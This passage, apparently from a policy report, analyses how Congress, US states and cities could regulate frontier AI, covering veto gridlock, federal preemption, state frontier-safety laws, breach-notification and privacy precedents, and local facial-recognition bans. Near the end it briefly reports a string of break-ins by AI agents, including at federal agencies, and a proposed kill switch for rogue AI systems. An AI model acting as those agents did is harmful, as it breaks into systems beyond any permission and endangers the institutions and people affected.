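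In the model, the majority would settle for 60, but real parties also think about the next election. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive Democrats in the House, wants to send Trump a bold bill every week, so that Democrats can campaign on whatever he vetoes and enact it in 2029. Truthdig's *Veto This* contrasts him with Senator Brian Schatz, who thinks the party should not waste energy on bills that Trump is certain to veto. If Casar's view prevailed, Congress might pass up a weak AI law that it could have enacted. But if Congress did pass a law at 60, the law would lie inside the gridlock interval, and the majority could not strengthen it until another incident or election moved the pivotal members.

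An incident seems more likely to break the deadlock by making current policy look worse than by changing what legislators want. Chen and Kappelman's study of votes after mass shootings suggests that shocking events rarely change legislators' preferences. An incident could even turn them against stricter rules. Andrew Garbarino, a Republican representative, told MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, that cyber defenders must be able to use advanced AI tools before adversaries exploit weaknesses. After an AI-run attack, a senator who agreed with him might prefer looser rules for the companies that make those tools.

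Voters may not put much pressure on the pivotal Republicans either. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in an NBC News exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* says the question also covered AI, and that 65 percent of Democrats but only 39 percent of Republicans gave one of those answers. The poll doesn't distinguish fear of losing control of AI from worry about electricity bills, so it is weak evidence that voters want an AI regulator. A clearer sign is a September AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast."

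### When the parties are split

Krehbiel's line works best when one issue divides the members, and AI raises several. *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (Roll Call, June 2026) described Democrats as split between compromise and sweeping regulation, with a leading House Democrat undercutting a bipartisan draft. Since the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause on advanced AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Senator John Hickenlooper wants outside evaluation of AI models, but also wants Congress to look at how to promote open-source AI.

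Republicans disagree among themselves too. Senator Josh Hawley has introduced a bill to make AI developers liable for harm, while Representative-elect Jace Yarbrough stresses the race with China. Senator Ted Cruz hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk.

Members also disagree about who should make the rules. In January, Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, asked the White House and the industry whether they would rather have regulation "from 17 states" or from Congress, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026). Preempting state laws could therefore be part of a bargain in which Republicans accept stricter safety rules in return for a single national standard. But Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* reports that more than 50 advocacy groups have urged Democratic leaders to give committee chairs only to members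 who refuse to preempt stronger state laws. If a bill that combined mandatory audits with preemption won over 15 Republican senators and lost 10 Democrats, it would have 61 votes, enough to end debate but six short of the number needed to override a veto.

Trump's position also depends on the issue. In March, the White House asked Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs from surging and teach Americans to use AI, among other things. If Trump would sign a bill on one of these subjects, Congress would not need enough votes to override a veto, and the Democrats would need only four Republican senators to join them.

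Congress can also attach a contested measure to a bill the president is reluctant to veto. In November, a scandal at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, increased concern about restricted chips reaching China. Members of both parties then tried to add export controls to the annual defense bill, and Lau and colleagues report that the House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions. The only veto Congress overrode in Trump's first term was of a defense bill. Krehbiel's model is therefore a poor guide to narrow measures and packages, though it fits fairly well for a stand-alone bill to create a strong AI regulator, which Trump would probably veto.

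### Major laws under divided government

Divided governments have passed many important laws. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), the political scientist David Mayhew counted 267 major laws enacted between 1946 and 1990. Congress passed an average of 12.8 per two-year term when one party controlled the presidency and both chambers, and 11.7 when control was divided. Some of these laws created strong regulators. A Democratic Congress and a Republican president, Richard Nixon, set up federal agencies for workplace safety in 1970 and consumer product safety in 1972. When Nixon vetoed the Clean Water Act in 1972, Congress overrode him by 52 votes to 12 in the Senate and 247 to 23 in the House.

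Krehbiel's model is compatible with much of this. Even when one party controls the presidency and both chambers of Congress, it seldom has enough senators to end debate alone, so deadlock is common under unified government too. The Clean Water Act also shows that a veto has little effect when at least 67 senators support the bill.

Other researchers think Mayhew understated the effect of divided government. Sarah Binder, in *The Dynamics of Legislative Gridlock* (1999), pointed out that he had counted the laws that passed but not the proposals that failed. She found that a larger share of prominent issues ended in deadlock when control was divided. William Howell and colleagues (2000) sorted laws by importance and found that divided government reduced the number of landmark laws by about 30 percent. A reduction of that size would make a major AI law less likely but far from impossible.

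Concern about AI crosses party lines, as concern about pollution did in Nixon's time, which is a reason to take Mayhew's finding seriously. But the parties in Congress are much further apart now, and Nixon signed most of the regulatory laws that Congress sent him. In 2023 and 2024, when Democrats held the Senate and Republicans the House, bills on deceptive AI in elections, high-risk AI and personal data failed despite support from both parties. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame Schumer's decision to hold nine forums on AI in private, which left the public with little understanding of the proposals. Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning the negotiations. If Hickok and Rotenberg are right, voting rules were only part of the obstacle.

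### Rival committees

A bill usually has to get through a committee before the pivotal senators can vote on it. The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) explains that the chair sets the committee's agenda and decides which bills reach a vote. AI falls under several committees, including those for commerce, banking, health and labor, and their likely chairs have their own plans. Maria Cantwell, the likely chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed a framework of safety standards, continuous testing and reports of serious failures. Three other Democratic senators have backed a permanent AI safety board within the Commerce Department.

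These Democrats might all prefer any of the plans to no law and still spend months arguing over whose plan should go forward while public attention fades.

In a November 19 letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Hickenlooper (2026) proposed a select committee on AI, made up only of senators. One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, replied that he favored a joint committee with members from both chambers and both parties. He also promised to pursue basic AI safety legislation in his first 100 days. His plan included mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and stronger oversight by existing committees, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026).

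Other senators were less enthusiastic. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Ron Wyden, the incoming chair of the Senate Finance Committee, wanted "to see the specifics," and that Sanders did not immediately endorse the idea. Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee at the time, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense." Lau and colleagues cite a report by the news outlet Semafor that some incoming House committee leaders were also lobbying against a select panel to protect their own authority.

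Van Hollen tried to avoid this conflict by leaving legislation to the existing committees. Such a joint committee would threaten nobody's authority, but it also could not settle which committee's bill should go forward. IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* describes a rule change he also endorsed, which might speed up AI bills. Bipartisan bills that had passed a committee would get a faster route to a vote by the full Senate, where they would need a two-thirds majority. Overriding a veto takes the same majority, so the change would save time for bills that could already survive a veto in the Senate but would not make other bills easier to pass.

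Schumer defeated Van Hollen on December 1 without taking a position on a joint committee. Three days later, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers had not agreed on a new Senate committee, preemption, or which core ideas belonged in a final bill.

The rivalry hinders investigations less, because several committees can look into the same company at once and none needs the president's signature. Democrats have signaled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. If several chairs subpoena a frontier lab's incident records, control over oversight will disperse somewhat even without a new law. Chairs would find it harder to investigate how the government itself handled an incident, because they can demand documents from the administration but cannot force it to comply.

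The best evidence of cooperation between the parties is the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members launched in November. Lau and colleagues say its leaders are two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Nathaniel Moran. (An AP story carried by WFTV says the founders are three Democrats, apparently by mistake.) The caucus plans to help write AI bills. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus will also use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to assess the causes and inform Congress's response. A shared account of the cause could prevent the kind of dispute that has stalled gun laws after school shootings.

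But a caucus is an informal group with no power to issue subpoenas or send bills to a vote. This one started with just over two dozen members from both parties, while overriding a veto in the House would take votes from at least 28 Republicans.

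## How US states legislate when Congress does not

Most states can pass a law with simple majorities in the legislature and the governor's signature, so a deadlock in Congress does not stop them. In NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, says of Congress that "they not only will not act, they can't act." He sees this as an opportunity for states to protect their residents.

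Usually, a scandal exposes a problem and Congress passes no general law. One state then legislates, and other states copy its law with changes. Companies with customers nationwide must either follow each state's version or apply one standard to the whole country. When the differences become costly, the companies ask Congress to preempt the state laws, and the states object. Legislation on data breaches and consumer privacy followed most of this pattern, but in both cases work on the first state law began before the national scandal.

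### Data breaches after ChoicePoint

In April 2002, hackers broke into a California government database that held payroll records on about 265,000 state employees. That September, California enacted a law requiring businesses and state agencies to tell residents when someone has obtained certain personal data about them without permission. The law took effect in July 2003, and no other state passed a similar law for the next year and a half.

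In February 2005, ChoicePoint, a Georgia company that sold personal records, began notifying about 35,000 Californians that thieves posing as legitimate customers had obtained their data. It notified only Californians at first because only California's law required it to. After attorneys general in other states demanded notices for their residents, ChoicePoint notified about 110,000 more people. Without California's law, most of the country might never have heard of the theft.

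More than twenty states had passed breach-notification laws by the end of 2005. By the end of 2009, 45 states had one, and the last two, South Dakota and Alabama, followed in 2018. Congress has considered many bills but has passed no general law, only narrower ones such as a 2009 law on health records.

California's breach notification law was probably easy for other states to copy. The basic duty is simple and costs a company little until a breach happens, and a legislator elsewhere could ask why Californians should learn of a theft when local residents did not. The state laws still differ in which data they cover, how soon a company must send the notice, and whether it can stay silent if it thinks harm is unlikely.

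### Privacy after Cambridge Analytica

On March 17, 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their permission. Facebook later said the number could be as high as 87 million. On June 28, just over three months after the first reports, California enacted the California Consumer Privacy Act. The act lets residents find out what data a company holds about them, have the company delete it, and stop it from being sold.

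The push for the law began before the scandal. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had filed a proposal for a public vote on privacy in the fall of 2017, and his campaign was collecting signatures when the story broke. In May it submitted about 629,000 signatures, and it needed about 366,000. A law passed by voters would have been hard for the legislature to amend, so legislators offered their own bill. Mactaggart agreed to withdraw his proposal if they enacted the bill by June 28, the last day he could do so. It passed both chambers with no votes against it.

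The scandal did help. Facebook had given $200,000 to the campaign against Mactaggart's proposal but stopped funding that campaign in April 2018. Public anger probably also made signatures easier to collect. The proposal might well have reached the ballot anyway, but it would have faced stronger opposition.

Other states were slow to copy California. Virginia passed the second comprehensive privacy law in March 2021, and most later laws resemble Virginia's, which is easier on companies. Virginia's law leaves enforcement entirely to the state's attorney general, for example, while California lets people sue over some data breaches and has created a privacy agency. The National Association of Attorneys General counts twenty states with comprehensive privacy laws.

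| | Breach notification | Consumer privacy |
|---|---|---|
| First state law enacted | 2002 | 2018 |
| National scandal | February 2005 | March 2018 |
| States that had copied the law a year after the scandal | More than 20 | None |
| States with a law | 50 by 2018 | 20 in NAAG's count |
| Federal law | None that applies generally | None that is comprehensive |

Cost explains the difference in speed better than attention does. Both scandals drew national attention, but a privacy law affects how companies use data every day. Frontier-AI laws could spread quickly or slowly. They directly affect only a few companies, most of them based in California, but those companies can afford to lobby in every state.

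In July 2022 a House committee approved a federal privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have overridden most state privacy laws, and California's leaders objected to it. The full House never voted on it.

### Three state laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois passed the main state laws on the most powerful AI models, all before the Hugging Face breach.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold that only very expensive models reach. Covered companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered companies must report certain serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent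 danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the larger companies.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The act requires the AI companies it covers to report incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee those companies.

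The Illinois legislature had already passed its frontier safety bill, SB 315, when House members released a draft federal AI law on June 4, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, groups SB 315 with the other two as closely related safety laws. That bill would take over regulation of transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports from the states.

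Fiefia's bill in Utah, HB 286, shows how closely states copy one another. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill used the same thresholds as California's law, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and the same 15-day deadline. Fiefia added a child protection plan for popular chatbots.

| Step | Date | Before or after the breach of July 2026 |
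|---|---|---|
| California enacts SB 53 | September 2025 | Before |
| New York enacts the RAISE Act | December 2025 | Before |
| Illinois legislature passes SB 315 | By June 4, 2026 | Before |
| House members release a draft federal AI law | June 4, 2026 | Before |
| House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | July 23, 2026 | After, but based on the June draft |
| Five governors act on AI | About September 2026 | After |
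| National Governors Association publishes its principles | November 22, 2026 | After |

The five governors, from Maryland, California, Illinois, Oregon and Virginia, issued executive orders or took other steps to set standards for AI within about a month, according to CBS News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*. The article links the pressure on governments to increasingly dire warnings from technology executives, so the breach was at most one of several causes.

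Most state legislatures do not meet in the fall, so their sessions in early 2027 will be a better test of what the breach changed. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. In the November elections, Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Republican voters are also open to regulation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. If support for regulation remains bipartisan, states are less likely to pass opposite laws on AI than on guns.

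### Pressure from the White House

The first major attempt to displace state AI laws failed in the Senate. House Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on such laws into a budget bill, and on July 1, 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) credits Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, with a large part in defeating it. The filibuster did not save the state laws, because the budget bill needed only a simple majority. Senators of both parties would not vote for a ban that came with almost no federal rules.

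Trump then tried to act without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needed judges to block the laws or state politicians to abandon them for fear of losing money.

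In Utah, a letter from the White House was enough to stop HB 286. In the letter, dated February 12, 2026, the White House told the leader of the state senate's Republican majority that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. A state House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. A White House official told NPR that the administration has never told a state it cannot protect children. Fiefia, the bill's sponsor, later defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent and plans to bring the bill back.

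Colorado also scaled back its 2024 AI Act, which regulated AI systems used in important decisions such as hiring. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, both sued over the law. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had voiced doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the legislature had already postponed it once.

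On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement relies on implied preemption, the principle that federal law can displace a conflicting state law even if Congress never said so. The FTC would treat a law like Colorado's as preempted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. If the FTC adopts the statement, it will only be the agency's reading of the law, which courts can reject.

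Neither the order nor the proposed statement has by itself overridden a state law. But the White House helped stop one bill with a letter, which gave it something close to an informal veto. That veto depends on state politicians wanting to please the president, so it should be weakest in the states that Democrats have just won.

### From a ceiling to a floor

In its March 2026 framework, the White House also asked Congress to enact a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI. States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers, and could decide where to allow data centers and how their own agencies use AI, according to National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026).

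Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, went further toward regulation in June with a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents. Hendrix notes that analysts at the law firm DLA Piper found traces of the California, New York and Illinois laws in these duties. States can thus shape a federal law even if it preempts their own.

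The draft met broad resistance. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, also opposed preemption, as did 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought that its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

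Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by Trahan's office, would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The bill doesn't define "new," so a court might spare existing laws, but Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The clause covers fewer subjects than preemption did in the June draft, but it has no expiration date.

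The bill would leave states some power to enforce the federal rules. A state attorney general could choose to receive audit reports, and could sue a company that broke the rules for up to $1 million per violation per day. If the US attorney general sued the same company over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. Any state that wanted to could therefore take part in oversight, even though control over the rules would consolidate in Washington.

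On November 19, after the election, Trahan proposed changing the clause to floor preemption, though she has not released the full text.

| Outcome | Who can make rules on these three subjects | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| No federal law | Every state | Each state, for its own law |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Congress and the Commerce Department | The US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in |
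| FRONTIER Act with a floor | Congress, the Commerce Department and any state that wants stricter rules | All of these, plus each state for its own stricter law |

If the bill set a minimum that states could exceed, it would add a federal decision-maker without removing the states, so it would disperse control over the rules more than leaving things as they are. But courts would have to decide which state laws are stricter, which can be hard. California's law requires a loss of control over a model to be reported only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so it could cover an event like the Hugging Face breach, in which nobody was hurt. If a state kept California's narrow definition but required reports within a day, its law would be stricter than the federal one on deadlines but looser on which incidents it covers.

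*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. On November 22, he still said that Congress could finish the work this year. But at a December 1 panel described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expected a comprehensive law within twelve months.

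### Companies, civil liberties groups and governors

Technology companies mostly argue from cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue that CCIA's chief economist expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate shows what preemption would be worth if state laws greatly slowed AI, but it is not independent evidence that they do.

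CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The total exaggerates the burden on developers. The National Law Review reports that about 250 bills that year concerned governments' own use of AI, and the states rejected or dropped most bills of every kind.

Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, makes a better argument, which is that state laws can conflict. He told the December panel that some states require websites to verify users' ages while also restricting the personal data they could use to do it. States could also define AI products differently, and he warned that small companies might leave a state whose rules they cannot afford to follow. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act in both parties want to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork," as Scott Peters, a California Democrat, put it in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

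EPIC agrees that Congress should lead, but wants federal law to match the strongest state protections. Courts could then settle direct conflicts between federal and state law case by case. Fiefia emphasizes speed, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI," and argues that states can try different rules and give Congress examples to build on.

Two Democratic and two Republican governors announced a set of principles on November 22 that would divide AI policy between Washington and the states, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026). Washington would handle national and international risks from AI development, and states would protect their residents and govern how people use AI. *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the governors also want independent safety reviews of advanced models and rules that neither favor large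 companies nor keep small ones out. The governors urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws. They will judge any attempt to do so by the association's principles of federalism, according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026).

This position protects the states less than it appears to, because California, New York and Illinois regulate how companies manage catastrophic risks from their models, which is close to the work that the governors would give to Washington. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would divide power in much the same way. Fiefia would likewise leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, yet his own bill would make developers publish safety plans and report incidents. If Congress passed strong rules, many state politicians might accept losing their frontier-AI laws as long as they kept their laws on children,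 fraud and consumers.

### Does a patchwork disperse control?

Fifty state laws do not necessarily mean fifty independent controllers, because companies often follow the strictest large state everywhere. The political scientist David Vogel named this the *California effect* in 1995, after the state's strict rules on car emissions. A company has reason to do it when:

extra cost of following the strict rule in other states < cost of treating each state separately

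This condition nearly always holds for rules on developing AI. Training a different model for each state would be very expensive, while a safety plan published for California costs nothing extra to publish for everyone else. The condition holds less often for rules on using AI. A chatbot provider can cheaply show a warning to users in one state and not in another, so differences between states are more likely to last.

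When companies follow the strictest rule, only the state that wrote it controls what they do. From January 2027, a developer that wants a single procedure for reporting incidents will have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline instead of California's 15 days. A ten-day deadline in a third state would not change that procedure. Control is still somewhat dispersed, because New York can be strictest on deadlines while California is strictest on something else, and any other state can pass a stricter rule than either. Each state's attorney general can also investigate violations of that state's law, which spreads oversight even when the laws are identical.

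State laws can also take control away from local governments. California's SB 53 bars cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

Compliance costs could also leave fewer companies in the market. A 2019 assessment for California's attorney general put the initial cost of complying with the state's privacy law at about $50,000 for a firm with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. That is at least $2,500 per employee for the small firm, but $40 for a company with 50,000 employees. If each new state law adds a similar cost, the burden would be greatest for small companies.

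In the earlier example, five AI providers handle 30, 20, 20, 15 and 15 percent of requests, and the effective number of controllers is about 4.7. If the two smallest leave because they cannot afford to comply, and their users spread over the other three in proportion to size, the shares become about 43, 29 and 29 percent. The effective number then falls to about 2.9, so control over access consolidates even though control over the rules has dispersed.

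The frontier-AI laws reduce this danger by exempting most companies. California's heaviest duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, and the law usually doesn't cover a startup that builds on someone else's model. The FRONTIER Act goes further, requiring its most demanding outside assessments only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Thresholds like these put the fixed cost on the companies best able to pay it. Schruers's warning about small firms applies more to broad laws on chatbots, age checks and automated decisions.

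If two states demand opposite things, a company cannot comply by following the strictest rule everywhere. It has to offer different versions of its product or leave one of the states. Each state then has real control over its own market, but its residents may lose access to the product.

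## How cities and counties restrict a technology locally

City councils and county boards can restrict a technology even when neither Congress nor their state does. In May 2019, San Francisco barred its own government from using facial recognition, software that identifies a person by comparing a picture of their face with a database of known faces. More than a dozen other American cities followed within about two years. These bans are now old enough to show how much control a local law gives a city, and how police, companies and federal agencies get around it.

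### From San Francisco to Maine

The bans on facial recognition did not start with a single scandal. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted 8 to 1 to forbid the technology at a time when the city's police said they weren't using it. Supporters worried about constant surveillance and errors. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) had found that commercial programs for guessing a person's gender from a photo misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men.

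Events mattered more in 2020. Boston's council voted 13 to 0 for a ban on June 24, a month after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis. The same day, the *New York Times* reported that Detroit police had arrested a Black man, Robert Williams, after facial recognition wrongly matched him to a shoplifter.

| Place | Adopted | Who must comply | What the law forbids | Main exceptions |
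|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | May 2019 | City departments, including the police | Obtaining or using facial recognition, or information from it | Federally controlled parts of the airport and port; the city may own phones with the feature if staff don't use it |
| Boston | June 2020 | City agencies and officials | Using it, or asking anyone else to use it for them | Evidence about a specific crime that another agency produced without Boston's asking |
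| Portland, Oregon | September 2020 | City bureaus, and private businesses in places open to the public | Use by the city anywhere, and by businesses in places such as shops and hotels | Unlocking a personal device, face detection in social media apps, legal obligations |
| Vermont | October 2020 | Police throughout the state | All use until the legislature authorizes it | Some drone searches; since 2021, cases of child sexual exploitation |
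| Maine | Mid-2021 | State, county and local officials | Most government use | Police with probable cause in a serious crime may request a search from the FBI or the state's motor vehicle bureau |

Only Portland's law applies to private businesses. Anyone whose face a business illegally scans can sue it for at least $1,000 for each day of the violation.

The city and state bans affect control differently. San Francisco's ban gave an elected board a veto over a choice that the police department had made alone. Maine's law took that choice away from every town in the state, including any that wanted its police to use the technology.

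### What a local government can control

A city's simplest power is over its own purchases. San Francisco's ordinance also requires departments to get the board's approval before they acquire other surveillance technology, such as license plate readers. Cities usually control their police too, so they can limit what officers do with a tool that somebody else owns. A third power is to decide what companies may build and where.

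Cities and counties less often have power over private businesses. In 2021 Baltimore barred businesses and residents from using facial recognition, but it could not bar its own police department, which was legally a state agency. The ban expired at the end of 2022.

All of these powers come from the state. According to *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a legal survey of local pauses on construction, about 31 states apply some form of *Dillon's Rule*, under which a local government has only the powers the state has granted it. Under *home rule*, a local government may act unless the state has forbidden it. Many states mix the two, for example by giving home rule to cities but not to townships.

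Virginia's Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that Fairfax County had no power to freeze developers' applications. Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, therefore concluded that it could not pause new data centers. Instead, it ended developers' automatic right to build them and now decides case by case, an approach that takes longer to set up than a pause.

### Retreats and workarounds

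In July 2021, Virginia barred local and campus police from using facial recognition unless the legislature specifically authorized it. A year later, a new law replaced the ban and allowed police to use the technology for listed purposes, such as identifying a suspect or a victim. The software must be at least 98 percent accurate in federal tests, and police may not use it to track people in real time.

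New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020 and reversed most of the ban in July 2022, when murders were rising and the mayor wanted police to have the tool for violent crimes. The council required regular reports on the technology's use. Politico counted 15 completed searches in the first ten months of reports. Nine found no match, and three of the six matches were wrong. One search led to an arrest.

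But those reports left out a larger system. In May 2025 the *Washington Post* revealed that New Orleans police had for two years received live alerts from Project NOLA, a private nonprofit with more than 200 cameras that searched for wanted people's faces. The council had authorized only searches for specific suspects, not live tracking. The police chief had paused the alerts in April, and a council member then proposed legalizing live use. The city's rules applied to the police, not to Project NOLA, which owned the cameras and the watch list.

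Police in some cities that restrict facial recognition have asked outside agencies to run searches for them. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had requested at least five such searches since 2019, and that none produced a match. A police spokesman said the requests broke the city's law, but the department faced no consequences. In Austin, Texas, which restricted the technology in 2020, officers received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighboring police department. Reporters may not have found every request, but so few searches over several years suggest that the bans reduced use substantially without ending it.

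A city's ban on a technology does not bind federal agents, because states and their cities cannot regulate how the federal government does its work. In 2021, Minneapolis barred its police from using facial recognition. But during the immigration raids there in the winter of 2025–2026, federal agents identified people with Mobile Fortify, an app that compares a phone photo with government databases. Illinois and Chicago claimed in a January 2026 lawsuit that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times nationwide.

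There is little evidence on how local bans on facial recognition affect crime. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Johnson et al., 2024) compared 268 cities between 1997 and 2020 and linked police use of the technology to lower rates of violent felonies. It found no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violence. But cities that buy facial recognition may also change their policing in other ways, which could partly explain the lower rates. The study also measured the effect of adopting the technology, and most bans came too late in the period to tell whether giving it up raises crime.

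### What carries over to frontier AI

A city can refuse to buy a frontier lab's models, require outside testing as a condition of its contracts, and limit what its police do with AI. In early 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia used the same kind of power to bar the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from state-owned devices. Residents could still use it on their own phones or download the model's weights.

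Facial recognition was easier for cities to restrict than frontier models would be, because police were among its main users and answered to local officials. Frontier models mostly serve private users and run in distant data centers. If Boston banned a model, the developer would lose the city as a customer, but the weights would stay where they were and anyone in the city could probably still use the model online. A supplier's decision can affect many more users. When Amazon stopped selling facial recognition to police in June 2020, every police department in the country lost access to Amazon's product, though some competitors kept selling theirs.

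New York City is trying to oversee the AI labs directly. On October 5, 2026, its council questioned staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, along with former employees of three of the labs. The city claims that no other government in the world had held such a hearing, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026). The hearing followed a string of break-ins by AI agents, including at federal agencies, according to Chen's *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (2026).

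The council was considering several measures:

- developers would have to disclose information about their AI tools;
- an outside party would have to validate some AI systems before anyone deployed them in the city;
- people harmed by AI could sue the developer in some circumstances;
- whistleblowers would receive part of any fine that resulted from their reports;
- a "kill switch" would shut down rogue AI systems.

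The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that Coxon thought a kill switch might help for a while but would not be enough without a slowdown in frontier AI development. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, hoped the bills would prompt the federal government and other places to act.

Like Portland's law on private businesses, the outside validation rule would regulate what companies do inside the city. Few labs would want to leave the New York market, so they might have a model validated for the city and then use the result everywhere. A smaller city would have less influence over labs. A developer could also offer New Yorkers a different version, and the city could do nothing about open-weight copies that people run at home. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) notes that even governors have limited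 power over a technology that crosses state lines and national borders.

The hearing gave the city some oversight of AI companies before any bill passed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, received a subpoena and did not appear, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce it. If courts back her, a city council can make a frontier lab answer questions in public. But the answers may not be very useful. When Menin asked each company to estimate the risk of a worst-case catastrophe, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer replied that she didn't know and that the exact figure didn't matter.

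### The pauses on data centers

Most local action on AI in 2026 concerned data centers, the buildings full of servers that train and run AI models. A *moratorium* is a temporary stop on accepting or approving construction applications, usually for six to twelve months while officials write permanent rules.

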